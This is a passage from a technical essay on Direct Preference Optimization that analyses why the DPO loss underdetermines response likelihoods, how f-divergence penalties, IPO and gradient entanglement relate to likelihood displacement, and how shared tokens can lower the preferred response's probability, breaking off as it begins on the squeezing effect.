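The objective behind DPO penalises every departure from the reference model, across the whole probability distribution. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so it can take the same value for a policy close to the reference model and for one very far away.

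### One equation for two probabilities

Suppose training multiplies the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor c. Each log-ratio changes by log c, the two changes cancel in the margin, and the loss stays the same, whether c is 0.9 or one in a billion. Other responses must gain the probability that the pair loses, but the loss has no term for them, so its value does not depend on which ones gain.

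Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, describe DPO as an under-specified classification problem. If the implicit reward should favour the preferred response with probability 1 − ε, any policy that satisfies the following equation is optimal:

π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) × π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)

This is one equation with two unknowns. For example, if the reference probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, β = 1 and ε = 0.27, the preferred response must be about four times as likely as the dispreferred one. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 meet this condition. So do 0.04 and 0.01, as well as 0.00004 and 0.00001.

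None of this contradicts the original derivation, because the KL-penalised optimum is one of these solutions. It would be the only one if the data linked every possible response to every other through comparisons. The comparisons would then fix all the differences between log-ratios, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would fix the overall level of the log-ratios. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove such a result for IPO, a close relative of DPO. They also give a counterexample with infinitely many solutions, in which one of three responses never appears in the data. Real preference data resemble the counterexample, since they usually contain only two of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt.

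The solution that training reaches depends partly on constraints that the standard derivation of the DPO loss leaves out. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists a fixed architecture, early stopping, weight decay and limited numerical precision among them. The paper also derives the same loss from a Gaussian estimation problem unrelated to RLHF. This problem is not meant as a realistic model of preferences, but deriving the loss from it shows that a loss need not inherit the properties of an objective from which it can be derived.

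Even the ranking of the two responses is relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.001 and the dispreferred one 0.1. At a margin of 2, the loss has fallen, but the policy is still about 14 times more likely to write the dispreferred response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* correctly points out that the loss can fall while the policy still favours the dispreferred response. It also argues that the derivation of DPO tacitly assumes such cases don't occur. That seems mistaken, because the derivation uses only differences in reward and holds whichever response the optimal policy makes more likely.

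### A penalty on the dataset alone

Asadi and colleagues show that a much weaker constraint leads to the same loss. They replace the KL penalty with one that covers only the responses in the dataset:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), summing over y in S_x

Here S_x is the set of responses that the dataset contains for prompt x, often just y_w and y_l. Every other response can gain or lose probability without penalty.

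At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response in the pair to the other cannot improve the objective, so the objective's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities must be equal. For a response in the dataset, this derivative is

r(x,y) − β × (log-ratio of y + 1)

The full KL penalty gives the same expression. Setting the two derivatives equal gives r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β × margin, which Rafailov and colleagues put into the Bradley-Terry model. This step does not use the penalties on unseen responses, so removing them does not change the loss.

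Summing the KL penalty over only the responses in the dataset changes the optimal policy. The full KL divergence is never negative, but the partial sum is negative when all of those responses have lost probability. The objective with the partial sum therefore improves when probability moves from the dataset to unseen responses that are at least as good. Asadi and colleagues prove that if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as a given dataset response, every optimal policy for this objective cuts the dataset response to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet because there are so many unseen responses.

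In the earlier example with three responses, the probability of the preferred response fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with the full KL penalty, and that of the unseen response C rose to 0.78. If the penalty covers only the two responses in the pair, the preferred response falls to 0.04, the dispreferred one falls to 0.01, and C rises to 0.95. The margin is 1 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the solutions of the weaker problem. Under the same condition, an unseen response with less than the highest reward gets a probability of zero, even if the reference model generates it often. Such a policy would be very far from the reference model but would have the same DPO loss as the intended policy.

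### f-divergences and the factor 1/e

Pipano and colleagues extend the argument to f-divergences, a family of measures of how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(y) × f(p(y)/q(y)), with f(1) = 0

The function f assigns a penalty to each ratio t of the new probability to the old. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. If another f-divergence replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, the derivation of DPO often still works, with f′(t) replacing log t in the loss.

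Pipano and colleagues show that f need not be convex, as earlier work had required. If the slope of f has a limit at zero, that limit must instead be minus infinity. This ensures that the optimal policy gives every response some probability, which is necessary for recovering the rewards from the policy. For every f that allows the derivation, penalising only the responses in the dataset leads to the same loss as the full penalty.

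Their second result generalises the factor 1/e. Suppose f has a unique minimum at t = c, where c ≤ 1, and some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every response in the dataset. Then every solution of the weaker problem gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability.

The proof is by contradiction. If a response in the dataset had more probability than this, moving the excess to the best unseen response would not lower the expected reward. It would reduce the penalty on the first response, because f is lowest at c, and would add no penalty for the unseen one. The original policy therefore could not have been optimal. For KL, the slope of t log t is log t + 1, which is zero at t = 1/e, so c = 1/e.

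Pipano and colleagues conclude that a loss can resist displacement only if the lowest point of its f is at 1 or above, and they designed a new loss, SquaredPO, to meet this condition.

This criterion can give different results for functions f that produce the same loss. Consider f(t) = t log t − t + 1. The two extra terms cancel in the divergence's sum over all responses because both distributions sum to one, so this f still gives the KL divergence. Its slope is log t, which gives exactly the DPO loss. But its minimum is at t = 1, so DPO would count as resistant to displacement under the criterion. Adding 9(t − 1) to t log t would also leave the loss unchanged, but would move the minimum to about 0.00005.

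The factor 1/e therefore depends on how one writes the penalty and is not a property of the DPO loss. If the penalty is written so that its lowest point is at 1, the preferred response in the three-response example falls to 0.11 instead of 0.04, again with a margin of 1. The lemmas show that the loss is compatible with no constraint at all on unseen responses, but they do not predict how far the preferred response will fall in training. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns optimal solutions and leaves out the behaviour of the optimiser.

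In practice, β does seem to limit how far the policy moves. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and estimated the KL divergence by sampling 32 responses from the trained policy for each test prompt. Larger values of β gave smaller divergences. They attribute this to DPO giving the model little incentive to change the probability of responses very different from those in the data. Small learning rates and short training probably also limit how far the policy moves.

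The sum of the two log-ratios nevertheless fell sharply in their experiments. This is weaker evidence of displacement than a fall in the preferred response's log-ratio, because a large drop in the dispreferred response's log-ratio could lower the sum by itself.

### Pairs with a certain winner

So far the margin has had a finite target. Most preference datasets do not provide one, because they record only one verdict for each pair, and the loss treats the preferred response as certain to win.

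The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin m grows, approaching zero but never reaching it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model can produce a preference probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite, and that the optimal policy then gives the dispreferred response a probability of zero for any positive β.

If many judges compare a pair and 80% favour y_w, the loss averaged over their verdicts is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.8, which means a margin of about 14 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 1. β therefore determines which margin minimises the loss, whereas with a single verdict it affects only how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows. A few more labels may not help much, since three judges who each favour y_w with probability 0.8 all choose it about half the time.

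To test this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a small softmax policy over three responses. The data contained one comparison for each pair, and together these gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on the top-ranked response for every KL penalty strength they tried.

In that experiment the winner ended up with all the probability, which is the opposite of likelihood displacement. But every response appeared in the data, so the lost probability could only move to other responses in the data. When there are unseen responses, the margin can also grow without limit while both responses become very unlikely, as long as the dispreferred one's probability falls faster.

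The invented policies below show how badly the loss can rank policies. The example uses one pair of responses, with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 0.1.

| Policy | Probability of y_w | Probability of y_l | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly writes y_w | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.509 |
| Almost never writes either | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ | 54.9 | 0.004 |

The second policy's loss is less than a hundredth of the first's, although it would generate the preferred response only once in a million attempts.

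Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, attribute degenerate policies to this lack of repeated labels. They argue that with one or a few labels per pair, DPO assigns implicit rewards that tend towards infinite magnitude. In the abstract of the published version, they write that even the probabilities of preferred responses sometimes go to zero.

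Training will not necessarily approach such solutions. A policy can also reduce the loss by making the preferred response more likely, and the loss alone gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. But if the likelihood of the preferred response starts to fall, nothing in the loss would restore it.

Measurements by Pipano and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs (passes through the data) on pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later epoch. For a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57%, so the decline does not always continue.

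RLHF has the same problem in principle, since its reward model also learns from single verdicts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits the data and assigns finite rewards. The KL penalty in the second stage can then balance those rewards. The penalty also applies to every response the policy generates, including those no judge has seen.

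### What a finite target margin changes

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own answer to certain winners. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF maximises the log-odds that a response will win its comparisons, which are infinite for a response that always wins. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. If β again stands for the strength of the KL penalty, the resulting loss on a pair is proportional to

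(m − 1/(2β))²

The target margin is therefore 5 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5. If the margin exceeds the target, the gradient changes sign and reduces the margin, which the DPO gradient never does.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a case with a uniform reference model and two responses, one of which is always preferred. DPO moves all the probability to the preferred response for every β. Under IPO, that response's probability is σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, so a stronger KL penalty (larger β) keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

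*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* concludes that IPO always regularises its solution towards the reference model, which is true of the margin but not of the two likelihoods separately. Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends only on the margin m, so dividing both probabilities by a thousand leaves it unchanged. The paper's own counterexample with an unseen third response concerns IPO. IPO's finite target therefore removes the incentive for an infinite margin but does not prevent the preferred response from becoming less likely.

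### When the average log-ratio must be negative

Because the likelihoods are underdetermined, the preferred response's likelihood can fall but does not have to. *From r to Q* argues that it cannot rise on average, but the argument applies only if preferred responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's outputs. Their average log-ratio then equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which cannot be positive.

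Even if SFT has produced such a match, the premise may not hold for the responses used in training, as opposed to fresh examples from the same distribution. Another round of SFT would typically raise the average log-probability of its training examples, even if the reference model had written them all, because a model can make those particular examples more likely while making similar text less likely.

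Nor does the premise hold exactly when developers sample two responses from the reference model and a judge picks the better one. The preferred responses are then a selected half of the samples. But the identity still applies to all the samples taken together, so the average log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses must add up to −2 KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). If M is the average margin, it follows that

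average log-ratio of y_w = M/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

average log-ratio of y_l = −M/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

With an average margin of 10 and a divergence of 3, for instance, the preferred responses gain 2 on average and the dispreferred ones lose 8. If the divergence is 8, the preferred responses lose 3 and the dispreferred ones lose 13. On-policy preferred responses therefore gain likelihood on average only while the divergence is less than half the average margin. The divergence is an average over the reference model's outputs, so it becomes large when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference model often produces.

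The identity does not determine the sign of either average for off-policy responses. This is broadly consistent with the mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues, where preferred responses became less likely only when both responses were on-policy.

### Is normalisation missing?

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute displacement to the partition function Z(x), which cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from another. They argue that because the loss does not contain Z(x), it does not push the model to keep its rewards normalised. One advantage of this explanation is that it also applies to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, whereas explanations based on the reference model cannot.

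Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training uses one comparison, in which B is preferred to A, and C never appears. The "unnormalised likelihoods" of A and B both fall, while that of C stays the same. The three now sum to less than one, so dividing by the sum raises the probability of C.

A language model has no such unnormalised likelihoods of whole responses. Im and colleagues themselves note that a softmax model's partition function is always 1. The implicit reward is normalised too. If the reward of each response is β times its log-ratio, then

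Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) × (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ π_θ(y|x) = 1

This holds for every policy, including one with severe displacement. When A and B lose probability, C gains it in the same update, so there is no separate normalisation error to correct.

The example also assumes the fall in B's probability that it is meant to explain. If A, B and C each had an independent logit, DPO would raise B's logit and lower A's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. For a change of 0.1, the probability of B would rise from 0.300 to 0.334, while A's would fall from 0.400 to 0.364 and C's would rise slightly, to 0.302. Something else must therefore lower B's probability. The cancellation of Z(x) cannot explain the fall, because a loss that does not depend on the common level of two likelihoods allows them to rise together as easily as fall together.

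Only the underdetermination already described remains of the account. Im and colleagues' method, N-DPO, adds a penalty on changes in the pair's combined length-normalised probability, which reduces displacement in their experiments. This shows that such a constraint is useful, but not that underdetermination causes displacement, because a penalty against displacement should reduce it whatever the cause.

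Their measurements of individual tokens may be more informative. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10, so a few tokens account for much of the fall in a response's likelihood. A missing constraint on whole responses would not by itself explain why the fall is concentrated in so few tokens, or why the likelihood falls rather than rises. Both depend on how an update that lowers the likelihood of one response changes the token probabilities of the other.

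## When the two likelihoods rise or fall together

The likelihoods of the two responses depend on the same parameters, so a DPO update can raise both or lower both. For a small step on a single pair, the gradients of the two log-probabilities determine whether the likelihoods move in the same direction.

### One token with independent logits

In the simplest setting, the DPO update makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely. Suppose that each response is a single token, that both tokens follow the same prompt, and that training can adjust each vocabulary entry's logit separately. The gradient of the preferred token's log-probability with respect to the logits is again e_w − p, where p is the vector of token probabilities and e_w is 1 at the preferred token and 0 elsewhere. The DPO update moves the logits in the direction e_w − e_l, where e_l is the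 corresponding vector for the dispreferred token, so it raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the dispreferred token's by the same amount.

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with the step. (An inner product, written with a dot, multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) The preferred log-probability therefore changes at a rate proportional to

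(e_w − p)·(e_w − e_l) = 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)

No probability exceeds 1, so this rate is never negative. For the dispreferred token, the same calculation gives −(1 + π(y_w) − π(y_l)), which is never positive. For every other token, it gives π(y_l) − π(y_w). If the preferred token has a probability of 0.3, the dispreferred one 0.2 and a third token 0.5, the rates are +0.9, −1.1 and −0.1.

The preferred token's probability also rises after a large step. If its logit rises by δ, the numerator of its softmax probability grows by a factor of exp(δ). The denominator grows by a smaller factor because no other logit rises.

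*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves the single-token result. The formula in the main text swaps the signs of the two probabilities, but the one in the appendix is correct. Neither version can be negative.

Likelihood displacement requires shared parameters. If every position in every possible text had its own logits, training could raise the probability of each token in the preferred response after the point where the two responses diverge, and changes to the dispreferred response would not interfere. Longer responses would then not change the outcome. They matter when parameters are shared because they contain more tokens whose probabilities depend on the same parameters.

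Even when each response is a single token, the logits in a real model share parameters, because the model computes them all from one internal representation of the text, which training also changes. In the single-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point in every run.

### Gradient entanglement

The calculation for shared parameters has the same form. Write g_w for the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) with respect to all the parameters, and g_l for the gradient of log π_θ(y_l|x). One step of plain gradient descent on the pair changes the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times βσ(−βm) and is always positive. Taking the inner product of each gradient with this step gives

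change in log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ C(|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ C(g_w·g_l − |g_l|²)

Here |g_w|², the squared length of g_w, represents the direct effect of training on the preferred response. The inner product g_w·g_l represents the side effect of training on the other response. It is positive when parameter changes that make one response more likely tend to make the other more likely too.

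Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each likelihood on the other response's gradient gradient entanglement. It has three possible outcomes, leaving aside ties:

| Size of g_w·g_l | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both \|g_w\|² and \|g_l\|² | Rises | Falls |
| Above \|g_w\|² but below \|g_l\|² | Falls | Falls |
| Above \|g_l\|² but below \|g_w\|² | Rises | Rises |

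The preferred response cannot fall while the dispreferred one rises. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the change in the margin:

C(|g_w|² − 2 g_w·g_l + |g_l|²) = C|g_w − g_l|²

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the margin cannot shrink.

For example, if |g_w|² = 4, |g_l|² = 9 and g_w·g_l = 5, the preferred log-probability changes by (4 − 5)C = −C and the dispreferred one by (5 − 9)C = −4C. Both responses become less likely, and the margin grows by 3C.

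C affects the size of the changes but not their signs. So for a given policy and pair, β, the learning rate and the reference model do not affect whether the likelihood of the preferred response rises or falls at the next small step. They can still affect the outcome of training, because they influence which policies it passes through.

These guarantees apply to log-probabilities and can fail for raw probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same one-step result but also claim that the preferred response's raw probability never falls by more than the dispreferred one's. The example above is a counterexample if the preferred response has a probability of 0.5 and the dispreferred one 0.1, because their probabilities then fall by about 0.5C and 0.4C respectively.

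### The response with the longer gradient

The conditions are easier to interpret using the cosine of the angle between the gradients, ρ = g_w·g_l / (|g_w||g_l|), which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when their directions are closer. Both likelihoods fall when ρ exceeds |g_w|/|g_l|, and both rise when ρ exceeds |g_l|/|g_w|. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, both can fall only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient, and both can rise only if the preferred response does. If the gradients are equally long, the likelihoods cannot both rise or both fall, however similar the responses are.

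In the example, ρ is 0.83 and |g_w|/|g_l| is 0.67, so both likelihoods fall. If a judge had chosen the other response, the labels would be swapped and the update would reverse. The newly preferred response would gain 4C and the other would gain C. Swapping the labels therefore turns a joint fall into a joint rise, and vice versa.

Jian and colleagues derive a related bound, which implies that the preferred response cannot lose likelihood while its gradient is at least as long as that of the dispreferred response. They also tested the conditions while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The preferred log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the dispreferred one fell throughout. The measured value of |g_w|² − g_w·g_l was positive at first and later negative, consistent with the rise and fall of the preferred log-probability.

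The reversal probably happens because likely tokens have smaller logit gradients than unlikely ones, so successful training tends to shorten the preferred response's gradient and lengthen the dispreferred one's. If the two gradients start at equal length, no cosine between them can make both likelihoods fall, but if training eventually makes the preferred gradient a fifth as long as the dispreferred one, any cosine above 0.2 will.

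SFT on the preferred responses would have a similar effect before DPO begins, because it makes their tokens more likely and so shrinks their gradients. This may partly explain why preferred responses lost likelihood in *From r to Q* only when SFT preceded DPO.

The number of tokens probably matters too. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so longer responses will often have larger gradients. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that the dispreferred response was often the longer one in the pairs their CHES score ranked as most likely to cause displacement. The score measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are.

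### Weighting the two gradients differently

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, ask what happens if a loss multiplies g_w by one positive weight, d_w, and g_l by another, d_l. Leaving out the learning rate, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

d_w|g_w|² − d_l g_w·g_l for the preferred response, and

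d_w g_w·g_l − d_l|g_l|² for the dispreferred response.

When the inner product is positive, the likelihood of the preferred response does not fall if d_w/d_l is at least g_w·g_l/|g_w|², and the likelihood of the dispreferred response does not rise if d_w/d_l is at most |g_l|²/(g_w·g_l). Chen and colleagues call the range between these limits the disentanglement band. With the numbers from the example, the band runs from 5/4 = 1.25 to 9/5 = 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, so it lies below this band.

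The next table shows the changes for several ratios, in multiples of d_l.

| d_w/d_l | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1.8 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The last row shows a drawback of unequal weights. With a ratio of 5, the dispreferred response gains more than the preferred one, which shrinks the margin that the DPO loss measures. Equal weights prevent the margin from shrinking, but they do not guarantee that the preferred response's likelihood rises.

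The band narrows as the gradients align. Its width on a logarithmic scale is 2|log ρ|, which falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. Its midpoint on that scale is |g_l|/|g_w|, or 1.5 in the example. A loss with this ratio weights each response in inverse proportion to the length of its gradient. Chen and colleagues use this ratio as the target of their reward calibration method, one of several remedies that rebalance the two gradients.

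IPO gives the two gradients equal weight, as DPO does, so its finite target margin affects when the updates stop but not whether a given step lowers the likelihood of the preferred response. SimPO divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, so its ratio is the length of the dispreferred response divided by that of the preferred one. If the gradient norm grew in proportion to the number of tokens, this ratio would be in the middle of the band. The proportionality probably does not hold exactly in practice, but it suggests that length normalisation may reduce displacement when dispreferred responses are longer.

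When Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses often both fell under DPO and IPO. Under CPO, a loss with an extra term that raises the preferred response's likelihood, both tended to rise, and the ratio was often at or beyond the upper edge of the band. These results fit the theory, but some agreement is inevitable if the steps are small, because the band follows from the same first-order formulas that describe the likelihood changes. The sign of the cosine is more informative. It was typically positive across the models and losses they examined, so in ordinary preference training the side effect usually works against the intended effect.

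### Which tokens align the gradients

Each response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so g_w·g_l is the sum of the inner products between the gradient of every token in one response and the gradient of every token in the other. When two responses are identical except for one token, the shared tokens before the difference, the differing tokens, and the shared tokens after it contribute differently to this sum.

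**The point of difference.** The text before the contrasting tokens is the same, so the inner product of their logit gradients is

(e_w − p)·(e_l − p) = Σp² − p_w − p_l

where Σp² is the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities. This is zero or negative whenever the two tokens hold at least half the probability between them. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it is −0.12. The gradients are opposed because each token would gain partly at the other's expense. People often describe this as a general property of contrasting tokens, but it does not hold if both are unlikely. If each has a probability of 0.05 and a third token has 0.9, the inner product is +0.715, because both contrasting tokens would gain mainly at the expense of the third. Even then, the preferred token gains likelihood in the setting with independent logits.

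When the preferred and dispreferred responses begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same contexts in both, so their gradients are equal and cancel in g_w − g_l. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this point in *TAB-PO* about structured data, where a model must extract records from a text and write them in a fixed format. They built dispreferred outputs by making small errors in correct ones, for instance by replacing a label with one the model often confuses with it.

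The shared beginning of the two responses does not contribute to the update, but the update can still change its likelihood, which depends on the same parameters. Any such change is the same for both responses, so it leaves the margin unchanged and can raise or lower both likelihoods together.

**The shared ending.** Identical tokens after the point of difference have different contexts, so their gradients do not cancel exactly. Let p be the list of next-token probabilities after the preferred text so far, and q the corresponding list after the dispreferred text. For a shared token t, the inner product of the two logit gradients is

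(e_t − p)·(e_t − q) = 1 − p_t − q_t + p·q

Since p·q is at least p_t × q_t, the expression is at least (1 − p_t)(1 − q_t), which is never negative. The two logit gradients therefore never oppose each other, even though DPO is meant to raise the token's probability in one context and lower it in the other. If the model's internal representations of the two contexts are also similar, the parameter gradients will be aligned too.

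### How a shared ending lowers the preferred response

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) first proposed, in *Smaug*, that nearly identical responses cause displacement. They linked the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to a small edit distance between the two responses, meaning that few changes turn one into the other.

An extreme case of parameter sharing illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that at each position in the shared ending, an update to the logits applies equally after the preferred and the dispreferred text. The update is then

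(e_t − p) − (e_t − q) = q − p

The logit of the shared token changes in proportion to q_t − p_t, where p_t and q_t are the token's probabilities after the preferred and dispreferred text. If the token is more likely after the preferred text, its logit falls, because the gradient is smaller where the token is more likely. The preferred response therefore raises the logit by less than the dispreferred response lowers it.

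For example, suppose only two tokens are possible at the position, and the shared one has probability 0.6 after the preferred text and 0.3 after the dispreferred text. Its log-probability then changes by −0.24C in the preferred response and −0.42C in the dispreferred one. The next table combines such tokens with the earlier point of difference, where the preferred token gained 0.9C and the dispreferred one lost 1.1C. It leaves out any change in the shared beginning.

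| Tokens in the shared ending | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.90C | −1.10C | +2.00C |
| 3 | +0.18C | −2.36C | +2.54C |
| 4 | −0.06C | −2.78C | +2.72C |
| 10 | −1.50C | −5.30C | +3.80C |

With four or more shared tokens, the drop in likelihood over the ending outweighs the gain at the one token that made the response better. A longer ending also makes the margin grow faster, so the DPO loss falls more quickly in the cases where the preferred response's likelihood drops most.

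The direction depends on whether the ending is more predictable after the preferred or the dispreferred text. If the probabilities were 0.3 after the preferred text and 0.6 after the dispreferred text, the same token would gain 0.42C in the preferred response and 0.24C in the dispreferred one. Pal and colleagues assumed that the correct continuation is more likely after the preferred text. This is plausible after SFT on the preferred responses, which trains the model to continue those texts, but less obvious for off-policy data that the model has never seen.

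Yuan and colleagues keep this assumption and prove a theorem about responses that share an ending. The theorem explains how correct tokens can lose likelihood even though a judge found nothing wrong with them. Fodeh and colleagues call the same effect in structured outputs "preferred-token erosion".

### Does similarity predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested whether edit distance predicts displacement on UltraFeedback. They ranked the dataset's pairs by normalised edit distance, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained models separately on each group. The average log-probability of the preferred responses rose in almost every group, and the few falls were minor. Edit distance therefore predicted displacement poorly in this dataset.

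This shows that nearly identical text cannot explain most displacement in ordinary preference data. It does not refute the analysis of shared endings. UltraFeedback contains free-form answers from different models, so even its most similar pairs may differ in many places. Edit distance also ignores which response has the longer gradient and which context makes the shared text more likely, and the theory depends on both.

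Responses with very different wording still have many tokens in common. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 vocabulary entries accounted for 55.1% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, and for 85.9% of the overlap between the two responses in a pair. A similar list for UltraFeedback consists mostly of punctuation, formatting and words such as "the" and "and".

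Saini and colleagues then removed frequent tokens from the calculation of the two gradients but kept them in the model's input. This lowered the average cosine between the gradients at every checkpoint they measured. The removed tokens also seemed to contain little information about quality. A separate reward model agreed with human judges 51.7% of the time, close to chance, when given only the frequent tokens, and 61.4% when given only the others. Text with missing tokens is an unusual input for a reward model, so these figures are rough.

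A lower cosine between the two gradients makes it less likely that both likelihoods fall, but they still can, because the outcome also depends on the gradients' lengths. Removing half the tokens from both responses may change those lengths as well.

*GAW-PO* tests the token-level explanation more directly. It calculates the inner product of each dispreferred token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred response, and with the average gradient over all preferred responses in the dataset. It reduces the penalty most for the tokens that align best with either one. The weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so the penalty is weaker on every dispreferred token. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the method raises the ratio of weights above 1 in addition to selecting particular tokens.

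To separate these effects, the experiments included random weights and uniform weights with the same average. Both did worse than the gradient-based weights on the paper's benchmarks, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. Benchmark scores are indirect evidence about likelihoods, but we should expect this result if penalising aligned tokens damages the preferred response.

### Likelihood curves from training

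Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared endings in a sentiment task, using the small language model GPT-2. When each response was a single token naming the sentiment of a text, the likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses moved apart, as the theorem for single tokens predicts. The two likelihoods moved in the same direction in versions where the same words followed the sentiment label in both responses.

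The comparison is useful because the model has to learn the same judgement in every version. Adding words unrelated to the sentiment was enough to change how the likelihoods moved.

The paper also reports results for larger models trained on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Under DPO, both likelihoods rose for Mistral 7B and fell for Llama-3 8B. The paper's discussion states that both fall under DPO, which contradicts its own curves for Mistral. If the training settings were comparable, the difference must come from the models, since the data and the loss were the same. According to the first-order theory, the preferred summaries would have had the larger gradient norms in Mistral, and the dispreferred ones in Llama-3. This makes it hard to predict displacement from a dataset alone.

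Both likelihoods can fall substantially. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of dispreferred responses by 26.35. The margin therefore grew by 14.45, even though a typical preferred response became roughly 150,000 times less likely.

The theory also failed to predict the result of the sentiment experiment, which Yuan and colleagues designed to illustrate it. They acknowledge that their measured gradients met the condition for the likelihoods to move apart, even in the versions with a shared ending. The inner product was small enough that, to first order, the preferred response should have become more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

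One possible reason is that the condition applies to each pair in isolation, but during training a response's likelihood also changes when the model updates on other pairs. If many responses in the dataset end in similar words, each update can slightly lower the likelihood of those words in all of them. Together, these small decreases could exceed the increase that a response gets from its own pair.

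The optimiser may also affect whether the two likelihoods move together. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step for each parameter, so the inner products that determine the likelihood changes should weight some parameters more than others. An ordinary inner product can then be too large or too small relative to the squared lengths, and so predict the wrong direction of change. The agreement that Jian and colleagues found suggests that the simple condition is often informative, but it is safer as an explanation of why the likelihoods can move together than as a forecast for a particular training run.

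## How pushing down an unlikely response favours the model's top choice

Gradient entanglement concerns the two responses in a pair. If both lose probability, other responses must gain it, and a similar first-order calculation can show which ones. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the calculation to any response the model could give, including those absent from the training data. They found that pushing down an unlikely response mostly raises the probability of the response that was already most likely, and named this the squeezing effect.

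### One update in three factors

Suppose a training step uses one context, u, and we want to know how it changes the model's next-token predictions in another context, o. (A context is the prompt plus the tokens of the response so far.) To first order, the log-probabilities change by

Δ log π(· | o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

where η is the learning rate.

G(u) is the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the trained context. For SFT on a token y, it is p − e_y, where p is the list of token probabilities and e_y is 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. DPO computes one such signal for each response, multiplies both by β and the pair's weight, and reverses the sign for the dispreferred response.

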